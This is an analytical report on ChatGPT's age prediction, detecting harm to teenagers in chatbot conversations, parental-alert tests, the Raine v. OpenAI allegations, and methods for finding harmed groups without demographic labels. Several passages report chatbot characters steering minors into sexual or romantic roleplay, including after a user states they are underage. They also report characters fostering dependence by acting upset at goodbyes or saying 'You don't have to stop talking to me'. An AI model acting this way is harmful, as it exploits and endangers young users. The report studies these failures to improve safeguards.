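precision = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + share of adults flagged × (1 − base rate))

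With a base rate of 10%, this is 0.904 × 0.1 / (0.904 × 0.1 + 0.062 × 0.9), or 62%. The table applies the same error rates to a service with one million users.

| Share of users who are minors | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 452,000 | 31,000 | 94% |
| 10% | 90,400 | 55,700 | 62% |
| 5% | 45,200 | 58,800 | 43% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 61,300 | 13% |

If 5% of users were minors, more than half of the people the system moved into a teenage version would be adults. To reach 90% precision at that base rate without missing more minors, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of adults, one-twelfth of its false-positive rate in the test.

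Minors may make up about 10% of ChatGPT's users. Press reports estimate that about 100 million people under 18 use it each week, and OpenAI claimed more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media. But users who say they are under 18 already get the teenage version, so the predictor matters only for the rest. If half of the minors gave their true age, the predictor would have to find the other 50 million among roughly 950 million accounts, a base rate of about 5%.

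### The reported 12% error

OpenAI's age predictor was at one point mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. With 100 million young users a week, that rate would mean 12 million mistaken for adults.

The figure emerged because OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text conversations. Its eight-member council on wellbeing and AI had unanimously warned against the plan, partly because minors would almost certainly find a way in. OpenAI told the Journal that its predictor performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. It had already postponed adult mode in early March, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* describes the delay as indefinite.

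Neither article explains how OpenAI measured the 12%. They do not give the date, the number of people tested, their ages and countries, or how OpenAI knew their true ages. They also leave unclear whether the figure includes accounts whose age the system could not predict confidently, which OpenAI places in the teenage version by default.

The estimate of 12 million depends on who was in the test. Suppose again that half of the 100 million minors gave their true age and therefore get the teenage version whatever the predictor's score. If the 12% describes only minors who claimed to be adults, it applies to 50 million people, and 6 million are in the wrong version. But the test may have included both groups, perhaps in equal numbers. The predictor uses stated age as a signal, so it probably makes few mistakes about minors who were honest. If it made none, an overall error rate of 12% would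 mean it missed 24% of the 50 million who lied, which is again 12 million.

The reports also omit the share of adults the system wrongly flagged as minors. A predictor that flagged everybody would miss no minors, so a 12% miss rate alone doesn't show whether a system is good. On a service with 900 million adults, each percentage point of wrongly flagged adults is 9 million people. OpenAI's comparison with industry standards is hard to check because it came without a figure for either error. The Next Web found no newer accuracy figure at the August launch.

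### Adult accounts that never switched

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for children, tested the predictor from outside. After the teenage version launched, its testers posed as young adolescents on several ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours, according to the organisation's assessment. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission.

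ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teenage version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, as Fowler (2026), a member of the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. ChatGPT's replies took this into account, and one began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but ChatGPT kept the accounts in the adult version and displayed no request for an age check.

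So the model that writes the replies had the user's stated age, but the system that assigns the version did not act on it. An operator has reason not to switch an account after a single sentence, since adults write fiction, quote their children and joke. Repeated statements that agree with a week of other evidence are much stronger evidence, and the operator could then ask for an age check before changing anything. As Common Sense Media points out, parents who see replies suited to a 13-year-old may wrongly assume that the teenage protections are on.

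The test was small. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers had entered the registered ages themselves. Common Sense Media does not give the exact number of accounts. If there were five, and the predictor caught 88% of such accounts within a week, it would miss all five in only about one in 40,000 tests. If it caught 45%, it would miss all five in about one in 20. The result is therefore strong evidence against a high detection rate for accounts like these, but weak evidence that the rate is close to zero. Even this calculation assumes the accounts were independent, although they shared a region and a set of topics.

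Seven days may also be too short for the predictor to identify a teenager. It uses the account's age and pattern of use over time, among other signals, and OpenAI has not said how long it needs. Fowler replies that a week is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version, and that OpenAI should either identify teenagers faster or require stronger age checks before giving access. The test included no real 19-year-olds for comparison, so it can't show how many adults a more sensitive predictor would flag as minors.

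### What each mistake costs

An adult in the teenage version loses access to some material, including graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. To get it back, they have to pass Persona's age check. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that a number of paying adults were stuck in the restricted version early in 2026. Some objected more to the age check than to the restrictions. One called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if asked for a selfie. These complaints show that some adults are mistaken for teenagers, but not how often it happens.

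The loss of privacy depends on what Persona keeps and passes on. TechRadar and Notebookcheck both report that OpenAI never sees the selfie or identity document. TechRadar describes the result OpenAI receives as a yes or no, while Notebookcheck, writing in August, says it is a date of birth. Persona says it deletes an uploaded document within seven days. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticises OpenAI for calling Persona an identity-verification service without plainly using words such as "biometrics", so some users may not realise what they are agreeing to.

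A minor whom the predictor mistakes for an adult can see the material that the teenage version restricts, and may see advertising, which OpenAI says it does not show to teenagers. Their parents get no safety alerts. The harm depends on how well the teenage protections work and on what else the adult version offers. Each error would do more harm if the adult version allowed erotic conversations.

Most minors who are mistaken for adults have no reason to correct the error, unlike adults who are mistaken for minors. Near the 18th birthday, a teenager who learns that the protections are about to end too early can verify their age or select "I'm under 18" when the new features appear, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. This helps teenagers who want the protections, but a 17-year-old who prefers the adult version can say nothing and keep it.

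### Choosing the threshold

The operator can now work out how sure it should be before it flags an account. Let p be the probability that the user is a minor, C the cost of flagging an adult, and B the harm that a flag prevents if the user really is a minor. Flagging has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + B)

If the harm prevented by flagging a minor is nine times the harm of wrongly flagging an adult, the operator should flag everyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. Under this cautious policy, most people flagged near the threshold will be adults.

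The right threshold therefore depends on what the flag triggers. The costs in the table are invented, with 1 set as the cost to an adult of spending time in a teenage version and then verifying their age.

| What the flag triggers | Cost to an adult (C) | Harm prevented for a minor (B) | Flag above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful replies for one conversation | 0.2 | 2 | 9% |
| Teenage version, with an appeal | 1 | 4 | 20% |
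| Age check before erotic content | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Account suspended until an age check | 10 | 5 | 67% |

A single score can serve all four purposes, with a separate threshold for each. On a service where 5% of users are minors, a threshold of about 5% for erotic content would flag nearly every account that gives no clear sign of adulthood, so it would be simpler to ask everyone who wants the content to verify their age. Suspension, which Anthropic uses for Claude accounts, needs far stronger evidence.

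Common Sense Media recommends treating every user as a minor until OpenAI has verified that they are an adult. In effect, this sets the threshold at zero. Hardly any minors would reach the adult version without defeating the age check, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to verify their ages or accept the restrictions. The policy makes sense only if the harm prevented is very large compared with the burden of a check, or if checks become much less intrusive.

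An operator that doesn't trust its own estimates of how bad each error is can compare the errors made under each possible setting. Zhang and colleagues tested their system with parts removed, which changed the balance between the two errors. Without similar past cases and information about timing, the system found 92.3% of minors instead of 90.4%, but precision on the balanced test fell from 93.6% to 86.7%. Among a million users, 5% of them minors, this version would find about 900 more minors than the full system and wrongly flag about 76,000 more adults, or 82 adults for each extra minor found. Another version, which did not have to quote evidence from the conversation, would wrongly flag about 9,700 fewer adults than the full system but miss 2,200 more minors, or four fewer adults flagged for each extra minor missed. The full system is the best of the three if missing a minor is between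 about 4 and 82 times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult.

These calculations need accurate probabilities. A model trained on equal numbers of minors and adults may give a score of 50% to an account that has only a 5% chance of belonging to a minor on the real service, so the operator has to adjust the scores to match the actual share of minors on the service before applying a threshold.

### Unequal errors in the appeal

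A false flag does little harm only to adults who can easily pass the age check, and selfie checks work better for some people than for others. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms that estimate age from a photo of a face. Errors were almost always higher for women than for men, and they also varied with region of birth and image quality. OpenAI's January post on age prediction gives no error rates for Persona's check, so these results show that such gaps can occur but not how large they are for ChatGPT users.

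Larger errors harm both the adults and the minors in a group. Suppose a scan is right on average for both sexes, but its estimates have a standard deviation of three years for males and four for females. To leave a margin for error, the service accepts only people whose estimated age is at least 21. The scan would reject about 9% of 25-year-old men and 16% of 25-year-old women, and pass about 5% of 16-year-old boys and 11% of 16-year-old girls. Lowering the cutoff would help the women but let more girls through. An identity document avoids this problem for people who have one and are willing to show it.

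Errors in the predictor and the appeal can also compound. Suppose the predictor wrongly flags 4% of adults in one group and 8% in another, and the appeal fails for 5% of those flagged in the first group and 15% in the second. Then 0.2% of adults in the first group and 1.2% in the second remain restricted, a sixfold difference, although the error rates differ only twofold for the predictor and threefold for the appeal. An operator that tests the two steps separately should also measure how many adults in each group remain wrongly restricted after the appeal, including those who never tried to appeal.

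## Detecting harm to teenagers in conversations

Even when an operator knows that a user is 15, it has to find out whether that user is in trouble by looking for signs of harm in what they write, what the chatbot replies and how their use of it changes over time. Some signs appear in a single message, and others only after weeks.

### One message or several weeks

| Signal | What one message can contain | What only a longer history contains | Harmless explanation |
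|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A statement of intent, or a request for help hiding an injury | Disclosures that become more frequent | A novel, an essay or worry about a friend |
| Disordered eating | Purging, fainting or plans for severe restriction | Calorie targets that keep falling | An athlete's diet or a health lesson |
| Sexual or romantic roleplay | The content itself | A character that keeps turning other roles into romance | The user is an adult who wants it |
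| Dependence | A statement that the user cannot cope without the chatbot | Rising hours, with less sleep, schoolwork and contact with friends | A new hobby or a week at home with flu |
| Secrecy from adults | A request to keep something from a parent | The same request about many subjects | A surprise party, or a parent who is dangerous |
| Late-night use | Only the time | Regular use at 2 a.m. on school nights | A night shift or a wrong time zone |
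| Failed attempts to stop | A statement that the user quit and came back | Breaks followed by heavier use | Exams or holidays |

The first three signals can justify a response to a single message. The others are weak evidence unless they repeat or occur together. A teenager who is awake at 2 a.m. once may have an exam, but one who is up that late every night, misses school and has twice tried to stop probably needs help.

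An account's history also helps with interpreting ambiguous messages. A question about bandages is usually ordinary, but it is worrying if the user disclosed self-harm an hour earlier. For some signals, the operator could spot a trend without keeping every conversation by storing a weekly count for each account, such as the number of messages its self-harm classifier flagged.

### What teenagers say about overreliance

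Dependence is the hardest of these harms to define, but teenagers' own descriptions give some idea of what to look for. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied posts from January 2023 to April 2025 in a Reddit forum about Character.AI, which then allowed users aged 13 and over. They searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", and kept 5,535 posts after removing duplicates and deleted posts.

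Reddit profiles rarely give an age, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, decide from each post's text whether the writer was a teenager. They instructed it to accept a stated or implied age of 13 to 17 only with very high certainty. The model selected 497 posts, and the researchers kept 318 after manually checking them for relevance.

In 18.9% of these posts, the author was frustrated at being unable to cut down. Authors described attachment to a character in 13.5% and putting Character.AI ahead of everything else, including schoolwork and friends, in 12.6%. Authors expressed shame in another 5.7%, and these authors often hid their use. In 4.7%, or 15 posts, the author had quit and returned. These figures are not rates among teenage users, because the search terms selected people who were writing about overuse.

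*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a later and larger study, narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 forums about several chatbots to 3,930 posts, which yielded 17,053 quotations. It adds evidence about the chatbot's part in the harm. In 801 posts, users described characters that pushed conversations into romantic, sexual or stereotyped gender roles. One user had created a parent figure that kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a character that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language. An operator can search for conversations in which a user says they are a minor and the chatbot then replies sexually, without predicting anyone's age.

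GPT-4o mini selected the teenage authors here too. It treated a stated age as strong evidence, mentions of school or parents as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence. In a test on 1,000 posts, its teenage labels had 95.4% precision and 74.0% sensitivity.

Neither study verified anyone's age. In the earlier one, a researcher read 100 of the same posts and agreed with the model fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74). This shows a person and a model interpret the clues similarly, but a 20-year-old who claimed to be 16 would mislead both. The model also gave almost identical answers across five runs, so its labels are repeatable but not necessarily correct.

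The selection method may also affect the findings. Posts that mention teachers or parents are easier to recognise as teenage, so the samples probably contain too many accounts of failing grades and family conflict. A teenager who wrote only about a favourite character is more likely to be among the quarter that the second classifier missed.

### A safeguard model for young users

General safety filters mainly detect overt harms such as threats and explicit content. They may miss a chatbot character that politely encourages a lonely 14-year-old to avoid other people. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark and a classifier for such risks.

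The researchers began with chat histories that 15 young Americans chose to share, 11 of them aged 13 to 17 and four aged 18 to 21. They split 344 conversations into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 918 of the exchanges risky. They then used language models to generate another 8,450 exchanges to cover rarer risks. The full benchmark covers 78 kinds of risk, including grooming, manipulation and emotional overreliance.

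The researchers then trained their classifier, also called YouthSafe, and compared it with existing filters on 2,921 exchanges.

| System | Risky exchanges found (sensitivity) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.1% | 92.6% |
| Perspective API | 23.0% | 69.7% |
| WildGuard | 35.0% | 90.9% |
| Aegis | 44.7% | 86.3% |
| Aegis, with the youth risk categories in its instructions | 66.3% | 83.5% |
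| YouthSafe | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The general filters rarely flagged harmless exchanges but missed most of the risky ones. Aegis improved considerably when its instructions described the youth risks, so part of the problem was that the filters hadn't been instructed to detect them.

The comparison favours YouthSafe, which learned from examples labelled by the same standard as the test. That standard is broad enough that an exchange is labelled risky when a character tells a teenager that he may well marry the girl he likes. A general filter that doesn't flag this exchange is not obviously failing. The description of the data is also inconsistent, because it puts all 8,450 synthetic exchanges in the training set but also puts 2,124 synthetic exchanges in the test set. If the two sets overlapped, YouthSafe's scores would be too high.

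For the category that combines self-harm, grooming and mental health, three of the general filters missed more than 84% of risky exchanges. YouthSafe missed 12%, but it assigned the correct category to only 59% of these cases. A service that alerts parents only when the label is "self-harm" would therefore miss many exchanges that the model correctly marked as unsafe.

False flags would be a serious problem in ordinary use. Based on the published figures, YouthSafe wrongly flagged about 21% of the safe exchanges in the test set, where about 63% of exchanges were risky. At the same error rates, about 56% of its flags would be correct in the teenagers' real chats, where 23% of exchanges were risky. If only 1% of exchanges were risky, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

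The test also treats exchanges separately, although the benchmark includes the conversations they came from. YouthSafe failed to flag one exchange in which a teenager mentioned being bullied and the character answered coldly. That exchange isn't alarming by itself, but ten like it in a week might be. The model also flagged a playful scene with a killer from a horror film as violent.

Yu and colleagues warn that a model designed for young people could be too sensitive for adults. But using a different classifier for each group can make their rates of harm look different when they are the same. Suppose an operator runs YouthSafe on teenagers' accounts and the OpenAI filter on adults', and 1% of exchanges are risky in both groups. At the error rates in the test, YouthSafe would flag about 22% of teenagers' exchanges, and the OpenAI filter would flag about 0.8% of adults'. To measure a gap, the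 operator has to run the same classifier on both groups and check its accuracy in each.

### Testing parental alerts and crisis replies

Detection also has to lead to help. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with accounts registered to adults, which never switched to the teenage version, and separately with accounts registered to teenagers. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can get an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation, and OpenAI aims to send it within an hour.

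The testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent account. They then posed as four teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and every one included an explicit disclosure. According to Common Sense Media's assessment, none produced an alert.

Longer tests produced four alerts. Before the teenage version launched, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for crisis resources. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them at crisis level, and these triggered two alerts within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither of the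 later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no more alerts followed as the crisis messages continued.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one disclosure is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and has since added this to a help page. Only some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than that, and Common Sense Media does not say how many, but it stands by its interpretation.

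The accounts that produced alerts had been linked for longer, contained far more crisis messages and were older, so the tests can't establish which difference mattered. Alerts about eating disorders began only on 10 September, so any earlier test of them was bound to fail. A clearer test would link new accounts a week in advance and then send one explicit disclosure from each. Even if OpenAI's explanation covers every missing alert, a parent who links accounts one evening because they are worried may get no warning that night.

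The testers also examined what ChatGPT told the teenager. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts needed a crisis response, and the testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
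| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The share of replies that mentioned a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. No reply about eating disorders mentioned a hotline in either period, though most pointed to some other resource. The three-point fall in the share of replies with any resource amounts to about six prompts and could easily be due to chance.

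Counting hotline mentions leaves out much of what makes a reply good. The clinical reviewers found much of the later advice sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to set a minimum calorie target for a user who wanted to restrict her eating, and urged her to tell her mother. But while nearly every earlier reply to a crisis prompt included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, only 13% of the later replies did.

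The launch may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the first tests (13 July to 17 August 2026) and the second (25 August to 28 September). Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped show whether the changes were limited to teenagers.

Break reminders failed, apparently because ChatGPT tracked the length of a chat instead of the time a person spent on the service. In nearly 2,000 prompts to the teenage version, the testers saw only two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. A teenager who often starts new chats could therefore talk all evening without a reminder.

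### Flagging and acting in Raine v. OpenAI

The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine concerns what a company should do after its systems detect a crisis. Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. The figures in the next two paragraphs are allegations made by his parents' lawyers in the *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message he sent and flagged 377 for self-harm content. Of these, 181 had confidence scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. By March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past 2 a.m.

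The complaint alleges that the system gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations, although the company could already block requests for copyrighted text.

If these figures are right, the trend was stronger evidence than most of the individual messages. If someone sends 2,000 harmless messages a week and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000, that person would get about two false flags a week, so two or three might mean nothing. Twenty in one week would almost never happen by chance if the errors were independent. But the errors often aren't independent, since a student writing a novel about suicide could set off dozens. A sudden rise is therefore a good reason for a trained person to look at the account, but not for an automatic call to the police.

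A rule that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 354 of the 377 messages. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged many more people across the service. Neither threshold would have caught a photograph that scored zero. Only a system that considered the earlier conversations could have recognised its meaning.

In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that a full reading of the chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described being ignored when he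 reached out to people around him, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

Both sides' figures could be accurate because they describe different responses. A hotline referral is part of a reply, and the conversation can continue immediately afterwards. The complaint is about steps beyond the reply, such as ending the conversation or passing it to a human reviewer. If ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals, it often recognised the danger, but another referral may no longer have been an adequate response by April.

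When the family sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its protections may not have worked as intended if the chats went on too long, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. OpenAI later announced parental controls and alerts. The case is now one of 12 that a San Francisco court is handling together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

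### Protecting everyone or only minors

Five of the eight cases in the motion to combine them involve deaths. Two of the people who died were 16 and 17, and the other three were 23, 26 and 48. Protections that apply only to minors would not have covered those three adults, even with perfect age prediction.

An operator can instead protect any user whose conversation triggers the harm signal, whatever their age. Suppose a service has 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, and in one month 300 of the minors and 1,350 of the adults are suicidal. A classifier detects 80% of the suicidal users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. An age predictor correctly labels 88% of minors and mislabels 5% of adults as minors. Assume the two systems' errors are unrelated.

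| Result | Protection for every flagged user | Protection only for flagged users labelled as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal minors reached | 240 of 300 | 211 of 300 |
| Suicidal adults reached | 1,080 of 1,350 | 54 of 1,350 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | About 1,000 | About 130 |

Protecting everyone reaches far more people in danger, but it also causes more false alarms. If the response is a gentler reply and a hotline number, 1,000 false alarms do little harm. They would do much more harm if the operator contacted someone's family each time.

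But some harms depend on the user's age, so signals in the text aren't enough to detect them. The same romantic roleplay may be harmless for an adult who chose it but is inappropriate for a 13-year-old. A rule that applies to everyone must therefore either restrict adults or leave minors exposed. It also misses teenagers who show no distress until late. Default settings for minors, such as a ban on sexual roleplay, can protect them before any harm occurs.

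Protection that depends on age fails for minors whom the operator mistakes for adults, and it stops on the 18th birthday even if the person is still in danger. Alerts to parents also require a linked parent account and a classifier that detects the danger. If 88% of the 300 suicidal minors were in the teenage version, 20% of those had a linked parent, and the classifier detected 80% of the minors with a linked parent, only about 42 would produce an alert. When the teenage version launched, Common Sense Media asked how many families had linked accounts and how often the system failed to send a warranted alert. According to its later assessment, OpenAI has published no safety data for individual features.

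Age restrictions can also cut users off from a useful service. Some of the Reddit users in the later study by Namvarpour and colleagues supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing a service that helped them cope. One stopped using a platform when it asked for a face check because they feared exposing personal information.

The two designs can work together. An operator can look for self-harm, eating disorders and dependence in every account, and give every affected user careful replies and suitable resources. It can use age only where age changes what is appropriate, such as for romantic roleplay, parental alerts and default time limits. If the age predictor then mistook a suicidal 16-year-old for an adult, the teenager would miss the parental alert but still get the hotline and a human review.

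### Companion apps and general chatbots

The same signal can mean different things on different services. On a general chatbot, a change from homework questions to hours of intimate conversation stands out. The Raine complaint describes a change of this kind over several months. On a companion app, intimate conversation and long sessions are normal from the first day, so comparing a user with the app's average could make four hours a day look unremarkable. Comparing them with their own earlier use is more useful, as is looking for lost sleep, missed school or attempts to quit.

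Fiction makes single messages harder to interpret on companion apps. A threat may be part of a horror story, and a user may disclose a real problem through an invented character. One Reddit user found it easier to describe their panic through a roleplay scene than to tell someone directly. A classifier that ignores fiction would miss such disclosures, but one that takes it literally would flag much harmless play. Users may also talk to several characters, so the operator has to combine signals across an account.

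The characters themselves can encourage dependence. In the same study, one user described a character that seemed upset whenever the user said they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. To detect this, an operator can check how characters reply when users say goodbye, mention a friend or try to stop.

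General-purpose chatbots can produce milder versions of the same behaviour. When a tester told ChatGPT's teenage version that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it acknowledged their concern and then wrote, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The testers had received the same sentence before the launch.

Sudden restrictions are particularly risky on companion apps. In the earlier Reddit study, 6.9% of posts expressed distress or anger about updates that removed features or characters, and Namvarpour and colleagues later quoted a user who had a panic attack on finding a site unavailable. An operator that detects dependence and immediately closes the account could therefore cause a crisis. Giving advance notice, reducing use gradually and referring the user to human support would be safer, except where the conversations themselves put the user in immediate danger.

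## Finding harmed groups that nobody named in advance

The comparisons so far all start with a chosen group, such as Portuguese speakers or teenagers. But a chatbot may also harm people whom nobody thought to compare, such as those who have just lost a parent. Without any group labels, an operator can still calculate the highest possible harm rate for a group of a given size and search its logs for places where harm is concentrated.

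### The worst case for a hidden group

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's one million users, or 10,000 people, suffer some harm. A group that makes up 5% of users has 50,000 members. Even if every harmed user belonged to it, its harm rate would be 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%. The harmed members of a group can never outnumber all harmed users, so

group's share of users × group's harm rate ≤ overall harm rate

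and dividing by the group's share gives

highest possible group rate = overall rate / group's share

The result can't exceed 100%, and in this example any group with 1% of users or fewer could reach that limit. The limit is lower for larger groups, so 20% is also the worst possible average for any group with at least 5% of users.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies this worst average in a more general form. It equals the average over the worst-off tail of the population, which investors call conditional value-at-risk. For a yes-or-no harm, the worst-off 5% of users consists of the 1% who suffered it and another 4% who did not, so the harm rate in this group is again 20%.

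That figure is usually too pessimistic, because it describes a group selected for being harmed. Li and colleagues let the analyst consider only groups defined by chosen attributes. A model estimates the harm rate for each combination of attributes, and the analyst then averages the highest estimates. If the attributes are topic and time of day, the estimates might be 10% for 2% of users, 5% for 8%, and about 0.44% for everyone else. The worst-off 5% of users then have an average rate of (2 × 10% + 3 × 5%) / 5, or 7%.

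An operator can also run the calculation in reverse, starting from the harm rate it will tolerate. If that rate is 6%, every group with at least 10% of users meets the standard. But these results hold only for groups that topic and time of day can define. If members of some group suffer more harm than other users with the same topics and hours, their rate could be as high as 20%.

### Two methods from model training

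Researchers developed two early methods of this kind for training models rather than monitoring them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that training usually minimises a model's average error, to which a small group contributes little. If members of that group get poor service and leave, the group contributes even less to the next round of training.

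Their solution, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model for the worst case among many reweighted versions of the data. The analyst chooses the smallest share of the data that a group can make up and still be protected. Choosing a smaller share allows more extreme reweighting. In effect, training ignores examples with errors below a threshold and gives extra weight to those with the largest errors.

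The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system. Crowdworkers copied out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English and rated the system. In a simulation based on 1,000 responses, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

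The method's guarantee is weak for yes-or-no harms. If 1% of users are harmed and every group makes up at least 5% of users, its formula limits the harm rate in any group to 100%, while simply dividing 1% by 5% gives a limit of 20%. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that unusual or malicious data can resemble a minority group, and they consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans.

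Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid focusing on such outliers by training two models together. One learns the task, and the other, the adversary, looks for types of example on which the first makes many errors and increases their weight. The adversary can raise the weight of errors only if they share a recognisable pattern, which the researchers call "computationally identifiable".

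Tests of the method used three datasets and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the smallest group, AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942 on income data and from 0.824 to 0.832 on law-school data. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it rose from 0.774 to 0.785, but AUC for the worst-off group fell from 0.674 to 0.658. A simple model could predict race from the other data with 90% accuracy in the income dataset and 94% in the law-school dataset, but only 61% in COMPAS. The method seems to help most when group membership can be predicted from the remaining data.

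*A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) describes the general aim when group data is missing entirely as improving results for the worst-performing unknown group. An operator monitoring for harm needs to find that group instead, but can adapt the adversary used for the first aim by training a simple model to predict which conversations contain harm from their topic, length, language and time. If the model predicts well on new conversations, harm is concentrated in a recognisable part of the data, and reviewers can read examples from it.

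The concern about people leaving also applies to chatbots. Suppose a group starts with 1,000 members, and each month 10% of those remaining are harmed and quit, with nobody replacing them. After a year, the monthly number of cases falls from 100 to about 28, although the chatbot is no safer.

### Searching with clusters

A more common approach is to group similar cases and compare error rates between the groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for a group whose average error exceeds the population's by a set margin and whose members are as alike as possible. Without the second condition, any 50 harmful conversations could count as a group because their harm rate is 100%, even if they have nothing else in common.

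A chatbot's operator can cluster conversations by content, as Clio does, or by behaviour, such as session length and how often a user repeats a question. The operator should leave the harm label out of the clustering, or flagged conversations may end up together just because the label groups them. The operator then compares harm rates between clusters and reads sample conversations from those with the highest rates to see what they have in common.

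Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, document a free tool for this kind of search from the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses an outcome to compare, such as the share of people whom an algorithm labels "high risk", and sets aside 20% of the data.
2. The tool puts all the remaining cases in one cluster.
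3. It selects the cluster in which the outcome varies most and splits it into two groups of similar cases.
4. It keeps the split if both parts exceed a minimum size, then repeats the process.
5. It assigns the reserved cases to the finished clusters and tests whether the outcome differs between them, with a correction for testing several clusters.

The researchers applied it to a formula that a Dutch education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents. The formula gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

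The tool had no data on migration background. It divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters, and the researchers then used aggregate figures from the national statistics office to estimate each cluster's make-up.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 26% | 57% | 16% |
| Labelled high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
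| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |

Data from 2019 gave a similar result. The formula labelled 46% of one cluster and 17% of the other as high risk. An estimated 36% of the first cluster and 14% of the second had a non-European migration background.

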